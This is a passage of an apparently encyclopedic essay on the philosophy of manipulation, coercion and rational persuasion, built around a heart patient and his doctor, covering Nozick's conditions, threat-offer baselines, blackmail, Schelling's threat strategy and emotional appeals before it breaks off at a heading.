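# Manipulation, Coercion and Regret: When Influence by Others Undermines a Person's Decisions

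## Persuasion, manipulation and coercion: the basic distinctions

Influence is anything one agent does that changes what another believes, wants or chooses. Rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion are three forms of it. Rational persuasion offers the target, the person whose decision is at stake, reasons and evidence that they can assess. Coercion gets the target to act, typically by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. Manipulation is influence that fits neither description and interferes with how the target decides. Philosophers still dispute the exact definitions of coercion and manipulation.

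Philosophers have written about coercion for longer than they have about manipulation. Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant all discussed coercion, mainly as the power by which a state enforces its laws, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, close analysis of the concept began only around 1969, with an essay by Robert Nozick. Close study of everyday manipulation began even later. The encyclopedia's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) traces one of the earliest sustained discussions to medical ethics, because doctors need their patients' consent and manipulation seems able to undermine it. The same worry now comes up about advertising, election campaigns, government "nudges" and online platforms.

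### One patient, one doctor

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) invented a patient for an experiment on how people judge decisions. He is 55 and has a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed, and it interferes with travel. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have it die from it. Suppose he cannot decide, and his doctor, who wants him to go ahead, tries one approach after another.

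She first describes what the operation would do for his pain, tells him about both the five extra years and the 8% risk, explains what he can expect if he stays on his pills, and answers his questions. If this changes his mind, she has rationally persuaded him. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, define persuasion as an attempt to affect a decision through the honest use of reasons. In their example, a doctor's evidence leads a patient with back pain to decline surgery.

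A patient who is given honest reasons may consent to a treatment without coming to prefer it. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, drew on about 200 video-recorded consultations at a Norwegian hospital, in ten of which the patient was reluctant to follow the doctor's suggestion. In one of the ten, a man awaiting a kidney-stone operation dreaded the needle for a spinal block and wanted general anaesthesia. The doctor asked about his fears and argued for the spinal block several times. He eventually consented, hesitantly, but apparently still preferred general anaesthesia. Fleisje uses "convincing" only for cases where the reasons change the patient's preference, and "persuading" for cases like this one, where the patient consents but his preference stays the same. Most other writers mean convincing when they speak of rational persuasion.

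The heart patient's doctor now tries framing, telling him, "Ninety-two patients in a hundred come through this." That is true, and he can work out the death rate from it, but the wording can still affect his decision. DeGrazia and Millum describe a study in which people in a clinic's waiting room watched one of two videos about angioplasty, a procedure for opening narrowed arteries. One video ended with the statement that 99% of patients have none of the complications, the other that one patient in a hundred has them. When the procedure's only purpose was to relieve chest pain, significantly more of those who saw the first video said they would agree to it. DeGrazia and Millum count such framing as manipulative insofar as it leads people to give a risk too much or too little weight. Some defenders of framing reply that a doctor has to state the figure one way or the other.

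Next the doctor sighs, tells the patient how disappointed she is after all the trouble she has taken, and goes quiet. He agrees to the operation because he does not want to upset her. She has told him nothing false, and the only penalty for refusing is her displeasure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a very similar case in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), in which a patient, unconvinced and somewhat intimidated, agrees to take a drug for the sake of a better relationship with the physician. They classed this as manipulation. DeGrazia and Millum would call it "motivational manipulation", which means intentionally causing someone to act on desires that he would not, on reflection, think a sufficient reason for the act. The patient's desire to avoid upsetting his doctor fits this definition because it is a poor reason to have chest surgery.

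Then she lies and tells him that nobody has ever died of this operation. This is deception, which means deliberately getting someone to believe something you think is false. She could also deceive him without saying anything false, by listing infection, bleeding and pain as the possible complications and leaving out stroke, knowing he will assume the list is complete. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify lying as a form of manipulation, whereas DeGrazia and Millum treat deception as a separate category.

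When the lie fails, she threatens to stop prescribing his pills unless he has the operation. If he has a right to the pills and cannot get them from anyone else, this is coercion. An honest surgeon may say something similar ("This operation or your life!", in DeGrazia and Millum's version) without coercing anyone, because she is reporting a danger she did not create. Whether a proposal is a threat depends on the baseline, which is the situation we compare it with.

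Finally she sedates him against his will and wheels him into the operating theatre. This is physical force, and it leaves him no decision to make. Many writers call this "coercion" too. The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied the word to both force and the threat of force, which DeGrazia and Millum call "occurrent" and "dispositional" coercion respectively. But the threatened patient still chooses, since he could refuse and go without his pills, whereas the sedated patient does nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas made roughly this distinction, holding that a man whom others drag along by force does not act voluntarily, while a man who acts from fear of violence does. It is simplest to call the first kind of case "force" and keep "coercion" for cases in which the target still acts.

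### A range of influences

Faden, Beauchamp and King placed such tactics on a range from controlling to non-controlling influence. Coercion, which they understood as influence by irresistible threats of harm, is at the controlling end, and persuasion by reason and argument is at the other. Everything in between is manipulation, which can alter either the choices a person has or how the person perceives them. Bioethicists still treat this typology as standard. For example, *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* (2025) starts from it in discussing patients who consent under pressure.

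Many kinds of influence fall between rational persuasion and coercion. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, lists incentives, offers, threats weak enough to resist, lies, slanted or withheld information, flattery, guilt and subliminal suggestion, among others. If all of these count as manipulation, then a professor manipulates her students when she promises extra credit for attending a lecture, and a husband manipulates his wife when he cheers her up with compliments after a hard day. Few people would use the word that way. Blumenthal-Barby's broader objection is that the group is too varied for a single moral judgment to fit all of it. Fleisje similarly objects that a deliberate lie and a particular tone of voice are morally quite different.

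Ranking the tactics on a single scale by how much control they give is also a problem, because it confuses the kind of influence with its strength. DeGrazia and Millum point out that the method someone uses is a poor guide to how effective it will be. A slight shove may not move anyone, and a threat to spill water on someone's shoes is likely to get a laugh. But if a stranger offers to pay for a child's otherwise unaffordable chemotherapy, the parent will probably agree to whatever the stranger wants.

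### Options and the way a person decides

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, distinguished manipulation from coercion differently in *The Morality of Freedom*. In his view, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals."

The contrast sorts most of the doctor's tactics well. Before her threat, the patient could decline the operation and keep his pills. After it, he can keep them only by having the operation. His reasoning may still be sound, and he might give in precisely because he has thought it through. The lie adds no penalty for refusing, but it gives him a false picture of the risk when he decides. Framing belongs in the same category as the lie if it does distort his judgement.

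Several cases fit less neatly. Suppose the doctor is bluffing and would never withhold the pills. Her threat then changes only what he believes about his options, yet it seems no less coercive, which is presumably why DeGrazia and Millum write that a coercer alters someone's options or purports to. Sulking is also hard to classify, because it plays on his feelings, as manipulation does, but makes refusing slightly worse for him too. Offers change a person's options but ordinarily don't coerce anyone.

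The hardest example for Raz's contrast comes from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, and Noggle (2021) gives it considerable weight in *Manipulation in Politics*. Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, having talked him down, and the clinic keeps him overnight. Smith has manipulated the police by giving them a false belief about his state of mind. He seems to have manipulated the officer too, but the officer knows what Smith is doing and has no workable alternative. Noggle calls what Smith did to the police psychological manipulation and what he did to the officer situational manipulation. If situational manipulation is really manipulation, then manipulation sometimes works on a person's options. Raz's contrast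 is still the best way to start sorting cases, but a complete definition would also have to account for what Smith did to the officer.

### What kind of influence, and is it wrong?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative (identification) from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong (evaluation), since it is easy to slide from naming an influence to condemning it. Combining the two questions can lead to odd results. Someone who defines manipulation as all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and who also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that only rational persuasion, and perhaps coercion, is ever legitimate, which would rule out the professor's extra credit. Blumenthal-Barby goes further and argues that the labels add nothing substantive to a moral assessment, which has to examine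 what a particular influence does to the target's autonomy and the relationship between the two people.

Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values and reasoning. DeGrazia and Millum give a working test for single actions. A person acts autonomously if he acts intentionally, with sufficient understanding and sufficiently free of controlling influences, and if he decided, or could have decided, in the light of his values. The test requires only sufficient understanding because nobody understands everything about, say, an operation. An autonomous person can sometimes act non-autonomously, for instance when heavily drugged or furiously angry.

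DeGrazia and Millum distinguish two reasons for caring about autonomy. It is good for people to run their own lives, and they have a right to do so even when they do it badly. The heart patient's doctor must therefore respect his refusal of the operation, even if his reason is foolish.

Consent is one way of using that right. A surgeon who cuts open a competent patient without permission assaults him. By consenting he waives his right against her cutting him in those particular ways, and the same act becomes permissible. DeGrazia and Millum list five conditions for valid consent:

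- capacity: the patient can deliberate and decide about this choice in the light of his values
- disclosure: the doctor tells him what she knows, has reason to think relevant, and could expect him to want to hear
- understanding: he grasps that he is consenting, how one signals consent here, and what he is agreeing to
- voluntariness: he agrees intentionally and free of another's illegitimate control
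- authorization: he says yes, signs, or otherwise gives permission

The doctor's lie violates the disclosure condition, and her threat, if it is serious enough, violates the voluntariness condition. A person who is forced has not consented at all. Whether sulking can invalidate consent is disputed. None of the five conditions requires a good choice, so someone can validly consent to a lip piercing that she later regrets.

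The most useful term for discussing wrongness is "pro tanto wrong", which means wrong so far as it goes, though other considerations may outweigh it. Most philosophers regard coercion this way. Few think it is always unjustified, because no society could do without some of it, but it needs a justification that plain argument does not. A pro tanto wrong remains a reason against an act even when the act is right on balance, so a doctor who could get the same result by taking more time to explain ought to do that instead of coercing the patient. A prima facie wrong, by contrast, is only presumed to be wrong, and circumstances can cancel that presumption entirely, as they plausibly do for misdirection in a card game.

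This section concerns ordinary manipulation, such as occurs in families, shops and hospitals. In the debate about free will, by contrast, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming someone's whole mind, for example by neurological engineering or brainwashing.

### Two kinds of regret

Regret seems an obvious sign that something went wrong in a decision, but the word covers two different things. Choice regret is the judgement that one decided badly, given what one knew or could have known. Outcome regret is the wish that things had turned out otherwise. Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002), in *Regret in Decision Making*, build a psychological theory on a similar division, between comparing outcomes and blaming oneself for a poor choice. A coin that is known to land heads nine times in ten shows how the two come apart:

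- Ann bets on heads at even odds and loses: she has reason to regret the outcome but not the choice.
- Ben bets on tails at even odds and wins: he has reason to regret the choice but not the outcome.

An operation is a similar bet with higher stakes. If the heart patient weighs the 8% risk, accepts it and dies during surgery, his widow will wish he had refused, but she need not think he decided badly. In *An encompassing account of regret*, Richardson (2025) argues that such regret is perfectly fitting, partly by using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who drives safely but hits a child. The driver feels regret, as we would expect, although he made no mistake.

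In practice, people find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students the heart patient's story, including the odds, and asked them to rate the quality of the decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When a physician made the decision, the average rating was 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. The gap was smaller when the patient decided for himself (1.00 against 0.75). Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, which appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. So a patient whose surgery goes badly may well conclude that he chose badly, even if he was only unlucky.

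Neither kind of regret is a judgement about the doctor. The man she lied to may recover, go back to the work he enjoyed and regret nothing.

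## Coercion: threats, offers and the baseline

The heart patient's doctor threatened to stop prescribing his pills unless he had the operation. If she had instead promised him a private room if he had it, few people would call that coercion, although she would still have made something he wants depend on his decision. Most attempts to explain the difference start from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion".

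### Nozick's conditions

Nozick asked what has to be true for one person, P, to coerce another, Q, into not doing some act, A. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his answer, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P's aim is to keep Q from choosing to do A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it.
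4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

The doctor's threat meets all six conditions, with "refusing the operation" as A. She wants to stop the patient from refusing, and she tells him he will lose the pills if he does. He believes her, would rather have surgery than lose the pills, and agrees partly to keep them.

A bluff can coerce, since Q only has to believe P. This led Nozick to separate coercion from unfreedom. Someone who gives in to a bluff is coerced but was free to refuse. Conversely, a man who does not know that he would certainly go to prison for robbing a bank is unfree to rob it, although nobody has coerced him. The sixth condition rules out people who comply for some reason other than the threat. Maximilian Kiener, in an entry on coercion for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, gives the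 example of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake but hands over his money out of pity.

Nozick's essay refines these conditions. "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" may well silence someone, but Nozick denied that it coerces them, because they would be no worse off if they kept talking. Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces that he will close the factory if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open, and commits himself to closing only to frighten the voters, he is threatening them. If he would close after such a vote anyway and is simply telling them so, he is warning them, much like the surgeon who tells a patient that he will die without an operation. *Coercion: Nozick*, a 2026 teaching handout, marks the case in between as disputed: the employer would close after such a vote anyway, but makes the announcement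 to sway the vote.

Some philosophers reject the fifth condition, under which a threat that Q defies is only attempted coercion. Whether a threat succeeds may depend only on Q's mood that day, and the person making it does the same thing either way. One compromise is to keep "coercion" for successful attempts and call the attempt itself "coercive".

### Why threats and offers need a baseline

Threats and offers both have the form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". A robber or a company selling a life-saving drug could say "Your money or your life", and one cannot tell from the words alone which of them is making a threat.

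The usual way to tell whether a proposal to a person, Q, is a threat or an offer is to compare the outcome Q likes less with a baseline, which is the situation Q would otherwise be in. For a robber's victim, the less-liked outcome is keeping her money and being hurt. Normally she would keep her money and not be hurt, so the robber is threatening her. For a travel agent's customer, the less-liked outcome is paying nothing and getting no holiday. That is the same as her baseline, so the agent is making an offer. Some proposals, which philosophers call "throffers", combine a reward for complying with a penalty for refusing. By this method a throffer is a threat, because refusing leaves Q below the baseline.

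Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what morally ought to happen, and the two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, but not because of anything the slave has done. One day he says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a disagreeable task. Suppose a beating harms the slave by 10 units and the task harms him by 3.

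| Situation | Value to the slave |
|---|---|
| What usually happens: a beating | −10 |
| What ought to happen: no beating | 0 |
| Under the proposal, if he refuses | −10 |
| Under the proposal, if he does the task | −3 |

The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because refusing leaves the slave at −10, where he would have been anyway, and doing the task makes him 7 better off. It is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, because refusing leaves him 10 below that baseline and even complying leaves him 3 below it. The moral baseline gives the better answer here, since a slave who does the task to escape a beating plainly acts under coercion.

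When the normal and moral baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one Q prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline (0) to the normal one (−10). In another of his examples, a drug dealer normally sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day also demands that the addict do a disagreeable task. Morally, the dealer ought not to sell the drug at all. But the addict prefers the usual arrangement, and compared with that the new demand is a threat.

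Relying on Q's preferences causes trouble. Michael Gorr asked why they should matter only when the baselines diverge, and proposed that they should always be decisive. But most customers would like their electricity free, so on Gorr's view a company that threatens to cut off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Relying on the usual course of events also causes trouble. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that any shopkeeper who raises a price would then be making a threat, even if the customer can buy the same thing more cheaply elsewhere and the new price is merely unattractive.

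### Wertheimer's moral test

Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is still the standard work, used a moral baseline throughout. His test has two parts:

- P proposes to make Q worse off than Q ought to be if Q refuses. Wertheimer thought this was often best understood as a proposal to violate Q's rights.
- Q has no reasonable choice but to give in.

He developed the test from American court decisions about contracts (where the legal term is duress), plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical treatment.

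The first part explains why two proposals with the same penalty can differ. Kiener compares an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Nobody ought to lose a job for refusing sex, but an employee who refuses to do the work can't complain about being fired.

The second part depends on both the penalty and what P demands. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but if P demands that he commit murder, taking the beating is a reasonable alternative.

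The main objection to a moral test is that it makes justified coercion hard to describe. Suppose a police officer shouts "Drop the gun or I will shoot" at a man whom she would be justified in shooting if he refused. She is not proposing to make him worse off than he ought to be, so by Wertheimer's first condition she is not coercing him. William Edmundson drew the general conclusion that if a state may justly imprison thieves, a law that threatens them with prison is not coercive. However, philosophers have for centuries treated law enforcement as one of the clearest examples of coercion.

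Wertheimer and several others reply that coercion can be justified. On one version of the reply, the moral test should be only whether the threatened act is pro tanto wrong. Locking someone up is pro tanto wrong but paying him a reward is not, so the law does coerce thieves, and the benefits of protecting property may justify that coercion. Edmundson thinks that a moral theory of coercion, properly understood, gives no reason to add the "pro tanto" qualification.

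Even if Edmundson is right about the theory, his conclusion has a practical drawback. The same police force can arrest burglars one week and carry out a forced migration the next. Citizens have reason to monitor that power before they agree on whether each use of it is just, and they need a word for it that does not presuppose the answer.

### Can an offer coerce?

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objected to moral definitions for a related reason. He asked whether an employer coerces a worker whose only alternative to a miserable job is starvation. Nozick's later view was that such a worker chooses voluntarily as long as everyone else has acted within their rights. Zimmerman argued that, on this view, we must decide whether capitalism is just before we can ask whether it is coercive, and by then nobody would care whether it is coercive. He also thought that coercion is wrong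 because it undermines freedom, whereas a moral baseline attributes the wrong to the coercer's breach of some earlier duty.

He therefore kept the expected baseline and accepted that the slave owner makes a genuine offer, but considered it coercive because it meets two conditions: the slave would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point, namely not being a slave, and the owner actively prevents him from reaching it.

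Zimmerman also required that a good deal be at stake. If T is the penalty, P coerces Q into doing A only if

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n,

where u is the value of an outcome to Q and n is a threshold. With the numbers above, the slave's difference is −3 − (−10) = 7. For "Your $199 or I'll throw ink on your $200 white blazer", it is about a dollar. Zimmerman was unsure whether someone who paid up in that case would be acting under coercion, and he doubted that anyone could fix n precisely.

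The case of two island employers illustrates the prevention condition. In the first version, A kidnaps Q, leaves him on a beach near A's factory, and the next day offers him a terrible job as the alternative to starving. In the second, B, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches Q first and offers him an equally terrible job in his own factory. Q faces the same choice in both versions, and both employers exploit him. According to Zimmerman, only A's offer is coercive, because only A took away Q's better alternatives. He made the same distinction between a seller who quietly corners the market in penicillin and one who has the only remaining stock after an accident destroys everyone else's.

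The usual reply is that even A's job offer does not coerce anyone. The coercion is in the kidnapping, which stopped Q from looking for work elsewhere, and A then exploits the result by making the offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be more about words than substance. Still, the reply has the advantage of identifying exactly what A did to Q that B did not. It also allows us to condemn B for taking advantage of a man with no better option.

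Lawrence Alexander raised a more serious objection, reported in a later encyclopedia entry also titled *Coercive Wage Offers*. He argued that capitalists could always give all their capital to the workers, who would presumably prefer that. By keeping it, they "prevent" a better starting point, so nearly every wage offer is coercive. Zimmerman had tried to block this argument by distinguishing between preventing someone from getting something and merely not giving it to him. But he did not say which of these describes an owner who controls access to capital, and it is hard to see how to decide without asking what the owner is entitled to keep.

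A journal editor put two cases to Zimmerman that raise the same difficulty. In the first, P steals a car that Q needs for his living and offers to return it if Q does a disagreeable job. In the second, Q had stolen the car from P years before, and P has taken it back and made the same offer. In both cases P removes Q from a situation Q strongly prefers, so a morally neutral account should treat them alike. Most people will probably feel that only the first offer is coercive. Zimmerman admitted that he was unsure about the second and suggested that some intuitions might have to give way to the theory.

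### Pressure on the will

The baseline is needed only to tell threats from offers. Some philosophers avoid the problem by looking at how much pressure a proposal puts on Q. Frankfurt's version is the most demanding. He holds that a coercive threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that it moves the victim to act whether or not he thinks it reasonable. Frankfurt set the standard this high because he was interested in when coercion removes moral responsibility, and a person whose will has collapsed could not have done otherwise. But few others have accepted it as a requirement for coercion. Many victims calmly compare the options and hand over the money because that is obviously sensible, and more information would not change their minds.

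Joel Feinberg required less for coercion in *Harm to Self* (1986). He described a coercer as someone who takes control of another person's options and makes it impossible for them to both refuse the demand and escape the penalty. The person can still do either one alone. Feinberg then judged how heavy the pressure is by how much the person fears or dislikes the alternatives.

Accounts of this kind imply that an attractive enough offer can coerce, and Feinberg accepted this. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child, on condition that she sleeps with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill or the mother poor, but she can hardly refuse. By Wertheimer's test, he coerces her only if she is entitled to his help, and Zimmerman would call him an exploiter.

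Pressure alone does not distinguish the millionaire's proposal from a hospital's ordinary offer to treat the child for a fee, which a desperate parent would also find irresistible. Feinberg's view is appealing because the millionaire's conduct is vile and the woman has no real alternative, but people have also done terrible things for fame, wealth or love without anyone concluding that the prospect of these things coerced them. His account also gives odd results for threats that most people would find trivial. A threat to pat someone on the back may coerce him if he is terrified of it.

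### The coercer's power

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argued that philosophers since Nozick have focused on the target of coercion when they should focus on the coercer. They ask how a proposal changes what the target stands to gain or lose, which requires a baseline for comparison, as he had already pointed out in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. Anderson returned to an older view, on which coercion is the use of a certain kind of power. A coercer can stop another person from doing most of what he might want to do, for example by killing, injuring, shackling or confining him, and either uses this power directly or threatens to use it.

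On this account, force is a central case of coercion. When police officers handcuff a suspect who will not come quietly, they coerce him, even though Nozick's sixth condition, that the person hold back in order to avoid a threatened consequence, is not met. Nozick's followers prefer to treat force separately because they are interested in why people give in and whether those people are to blame for what they then do. Anderson argues that force and threats are often part of a single activity. A prison holds its inmates with walls as well as with penalties for escaping, and it would be strange to say that only the penalties are coercive.

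On his account, a threat can also coerce without changing anybody's behaviour. A law against murder, for example, coerces even if most people would never kill anyone and the rest ignore the penalty. Nozick, by contrast, requires that Q give up some particular act because of the threat.

Bluffs look like a counterexample, because a man with a toy gun has no power over the cashier who believes him. Anderson replied that the bluffer free-rides on what real gunmen have done to people who defied them. If too many robbers carried toy guns, cashiers would stop believing any of them. This explains why bluffing works in general, but it is less clear that it explains why this bluffer, who could not have hurt anyone, coerces the cashier.

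Anderson presented his account as free of contestable moral assumptions, at least in the central cases, but it does rely on a judgement about fault. If someone falls into a deep hole through his own foolishness, the only passer-by with a rope has enormous control over him, but Anderson did not count this as the kind of power that matters. It would count if the passer-by had dug the hole and pushed him in. Anderson similarly regarded blackmail over a person's own secret misdeeds as of less interest, because the victim put himself in the blackmailer's power. Blackmail over someone's ancestry or homosexuality, in a society where exposure would be dangerous, is much closer to his central cases.

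The competing accounts partly reflect different purposes. Kiener reports that Mitchell Berman and others have suggested that no single concept of coercion fits every context. Suppose someone threatens to break your window unless you kill a stranger. He has wronged you by making the threat, but it would not excuse the killing. If he used the same threat to make you sign a contract, it would not necessarily invalidate your consent either, since you could let him break the window and sue him. Wertheimer's test is well suited to questions about blame and consent, because it depends on whether Q was entitled to give in. Anderson's approach is more useful for questions about who holds dangerous power over whom.

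### Blackmail and the wrongness of threats

Suppose Green threatens to beat Brown up if he goes to Malibu, so he stays away and she never touches him. White (2015), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, used this example to show that we need to explain why making a threat is wrong separately from why carrying it out would be wrong.

According to Berman, a threat is wrong if the threatened act would be wrong, and permissible otherwise. This gives the right answer in many everyday cases. A basketball coach may threaten late players with extra laps, and a car buyer may threaten to go to another dealer.

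White gave a pair of cases in which this factor seems to determine whether a threat is acceptable. A supervisor tells an employee to hand in his reports by the end of the day or lose his job. That seems acceptable, but threatening to slash his tyres instead would not be, even though he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. An account based on pressure cannot explain why the threat to the tyres is the objectionable one, since the demand is the same and the threat is easier to resist. Similarly, a private investigator may refuse to look for stolen jewels without a $1,000 payment, but a police detective may not, because he has a duty to investigate.

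Blackmail is the standard counterexample to Berman's view. Someone who discovers an affair may be free to reveal it or keep quiet, yet it seems wrong to demand money for silence. In another of White's examples, a man threatens to burn the only copy of his book manuscript unless a woman goes out with him. He has every right to burn it, but he should not use that threat to get a date. Nuclear deterrence may be a counterexample in the other direction, if it is sometimes right to threaten retaliation that would be wrong to carry out.

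White therefore kept only half of the principle. If carrying out a threat would be wrong, there is a moral presumption against making it, but a threat can also be wrong when the threatened act is permissible. The presumption can be overridden. Suppose a friend threatens to cheat on his own wife unless you stay faithful to yours. He does not intend to do it, and his wife is in on the plan. White thought this threat might be acceptable because the friend is only trying to get you to do what you are already obliged to do.

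He explains the wrong of coercion as a shift of responsibility. Green ought not to assault Brown, whatever he does. By threatening him, she makes him responsible for ensuring that she behaves as she should, and he ought not to have to bear that burden. Similarly, the man with the manuscript tries to make the woman responsible for saving his career, which is his own business to look after. Blackmail seems to fit as well, because the victim must pay to control the blackmailer's own decision about whether to speak.

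This account covers both the cases that Berman's principle explains and those it does not, but it still requires a prior view about who should be responsible for what. A coach can legitimately make it a player's responsibility to avoid extra laps, and White needs a reason why a blackmailer cannot legitimately make it a victim's responsibility to keep a secret from being revealed. People will disagree about such responsibilities in difficult cases. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), a prosecutor offered a man accused of forgery five years in prison if he pleaded guilty, and threatened otherwise to charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a life sentence. The US Supreme Court allowed the threat because the prosecutor was entitled to bring the heavier charge. Someone who thinks a defendant should not have to give up his trial to avoid a life sentence will not find that reason sufficient.

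More recently, Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, locates the wrong in the relationship between the two people, arguing that coercion is objectionable because it subordinates the victim. This fits a mugging well. The manuscript case is harder to explain this way, because a man who can only threaten to ruin himself does not seem to have much power over the other person.

### Why giving in can invite more threats

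The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person who makes a threat often commits himself to doing something he would rather not do if the threat fails. Once a shopkeeper has refused to pay a racketeer, smashing the shop window earns the racketeer nothing and may get him arrested. The threat works only if the shopkeeper believes he would do it anyway, so it can help to look unreasonable. In Schelling's example, a man at the door who says he will stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

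The shopkeeper has to think beyond the first demand. Suppose the racketeer wants 100 a month and would otherwise do 400 worth of damage. If this were the only demand, paying would be rational, since it would save the shopkeeper 300. But if he becomes known as someone who pays, the racketeer will come back every month, and by the fifth month the shopkeeper will have paid 500. If he had refused at the start and convinced the racketeer that he would never pay, he would have lost 400 once.

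The racketeer can make a similar calculation. Suppose that carrying out the threat costs him 50 in effort and risk, and that he always carries it out if the shopkeeper refuses. If p is the probability that the shopkeeper pays, the racketeer can expect to gain 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50. This is positive only when p is greater than one third, so he has no reason to threaten a shopkeeper who he thinks is less likely to pay than that.

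A reputation for refusing to pay is hard to acquire for the same reason that a threat is hard to make believable. When the demand comes, the victim is better off paying, and the racketeer knows it. One solution is to make payment impossible. If the law freezes the bank accounts of a kidnapped man's family, criminals have less reason to kidnap other rich people, but the family may lose him because they cannot pay.

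Society faces a version of this choice when it decides whether to excuse people for what they do under threat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, excusing people generously makes it more reasonable for them to give in, and so makes coercion more worthwhile. A strict rule would discourage coercers if they knew about it and believed their victims would obey it. By contrast, excusing people who act under pressure from storms or illnesses does not make storms or illnesses more frequent.

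A reputation for refusing helps least against a very powerful coercer. Gideon Yaffe observed that coercers rarely insist on the penalty they first mention, and will usually look for whatever makes the victim comply. If threatening to break a shopkeeper's windows does not persuade him, a racketeer may threaten his children instead.

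## Rational persuasion, emotional appeals and selective truth

A doctor can steer a patient's decision without threatening him. One simple rule for avoiding this would be to give him only true reasons and not appeal to his emotions. Much writing on paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good, assumes something like this rule. John Stuart Mill opposed compelling a person for his own benefit but allowed "remonstrating", "reasoning", "persuading" and "entreating". According to Cholbi (2016), remarks like this suggest that the trouble with paternalism is its use of means that are less than fully rational. But Mill's list includes entreating, which usually involves more than presenting evidence.

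The rule forbids some emotional appeals that seem innocent, and it fails to rule out steering someone with only true statements.

### Appeals to emotion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Blumenthal-Barby, uses graphic warnings about smoking and about texting while driving as examples of non-rational influence that is not obviously manipulative. A plausible explanation is that people can know a risk and still give it almost no weight when they light a cigarette. A long-term smoker learns nothing new from a photograph of a diseased lung on the packet, but it brings the smoker's fear closer to the real size of the danger. A leaflet with a genuine photograph of a child who had a one-in-a-million reaction to a vaccine would move parents' fear further from the real size of the danger.

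Moral arguments often rely on feelings too. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks the other person to imagine being on the receiving end. A landlord may know that eviction is unpleasant without grasping how unpleasant until she imagines carrying her own children's beds out to the pavement. Imagining this helps her understand something relevant to her decision, and banning such appeals would rule out much ordinary moral persuasion.

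Dressing well for a job interview is a third case. A suit worn for one day is poor evidence of what an applicant is like the rest of the year, so any effect it has on the interviewer is largely non-rational. But interviewers know that applicants dress up and can allow for it, so an applicant who came in gardening clothes might well mislead them more.

We could deal with these cases by counting some emotional appeals as reasons. But as the encyclopedia points out, we would then have to say which ones, and that is close to the question we started with. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed that in democratic persuasion, speakers may appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. This rules out a politician stirring up a fear he does not feel, but it also seems to rule out some harmless conduct. A surgeon who has done a thousand bypass operations may feel no dread of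 them, but she can properly encourage a patient to take his own dread seriously.

Asking whether the emotion fits the facts seems more promising, and several definitions of manipulation use this idea. If the heart patient's doctor asks him to picture a walking holiday without chest pain, the hope she arouses is reasonable, because the operation would relieve the pain. If she sulks, she makes him feel guilty about refusing, although he does not owe it to her to have surgery.

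Even appropriate emotions can together give someone a slanted picture. Suppose she describes the holiday in detail but mentions the 8% death rate only as a number. His hope is reasonable, but he has vividly imagined only one of the possible outcomes. The fault lies in what she chose to describe in detail, and she could be selective in the same way without arousing any emotion.

### Choosing which truths to tell

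Nobody can mention every relevant fact, so every speaker chooses which ones to include. Even an accurate and useful nutrition label may lead shoppers to think more about health and less about taste.

Whether a selection of facts misleads depends partly on what the listener expects. A car buyer knows that the salesman won't volunteer the model's faults, and can look them up elsewhere. A patient expects his doctor to mention serious risks, so the heart patient's doctor could deceive him just by leaving out the risk of stroke. Some philosophers call it "rational manipulation" when a speaker suppresses relevant evidence and the listener has no reason to suspect it.

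Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that selecting which information to provide can steer even a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what the speaker is doing.

### The prosecutor and the judge

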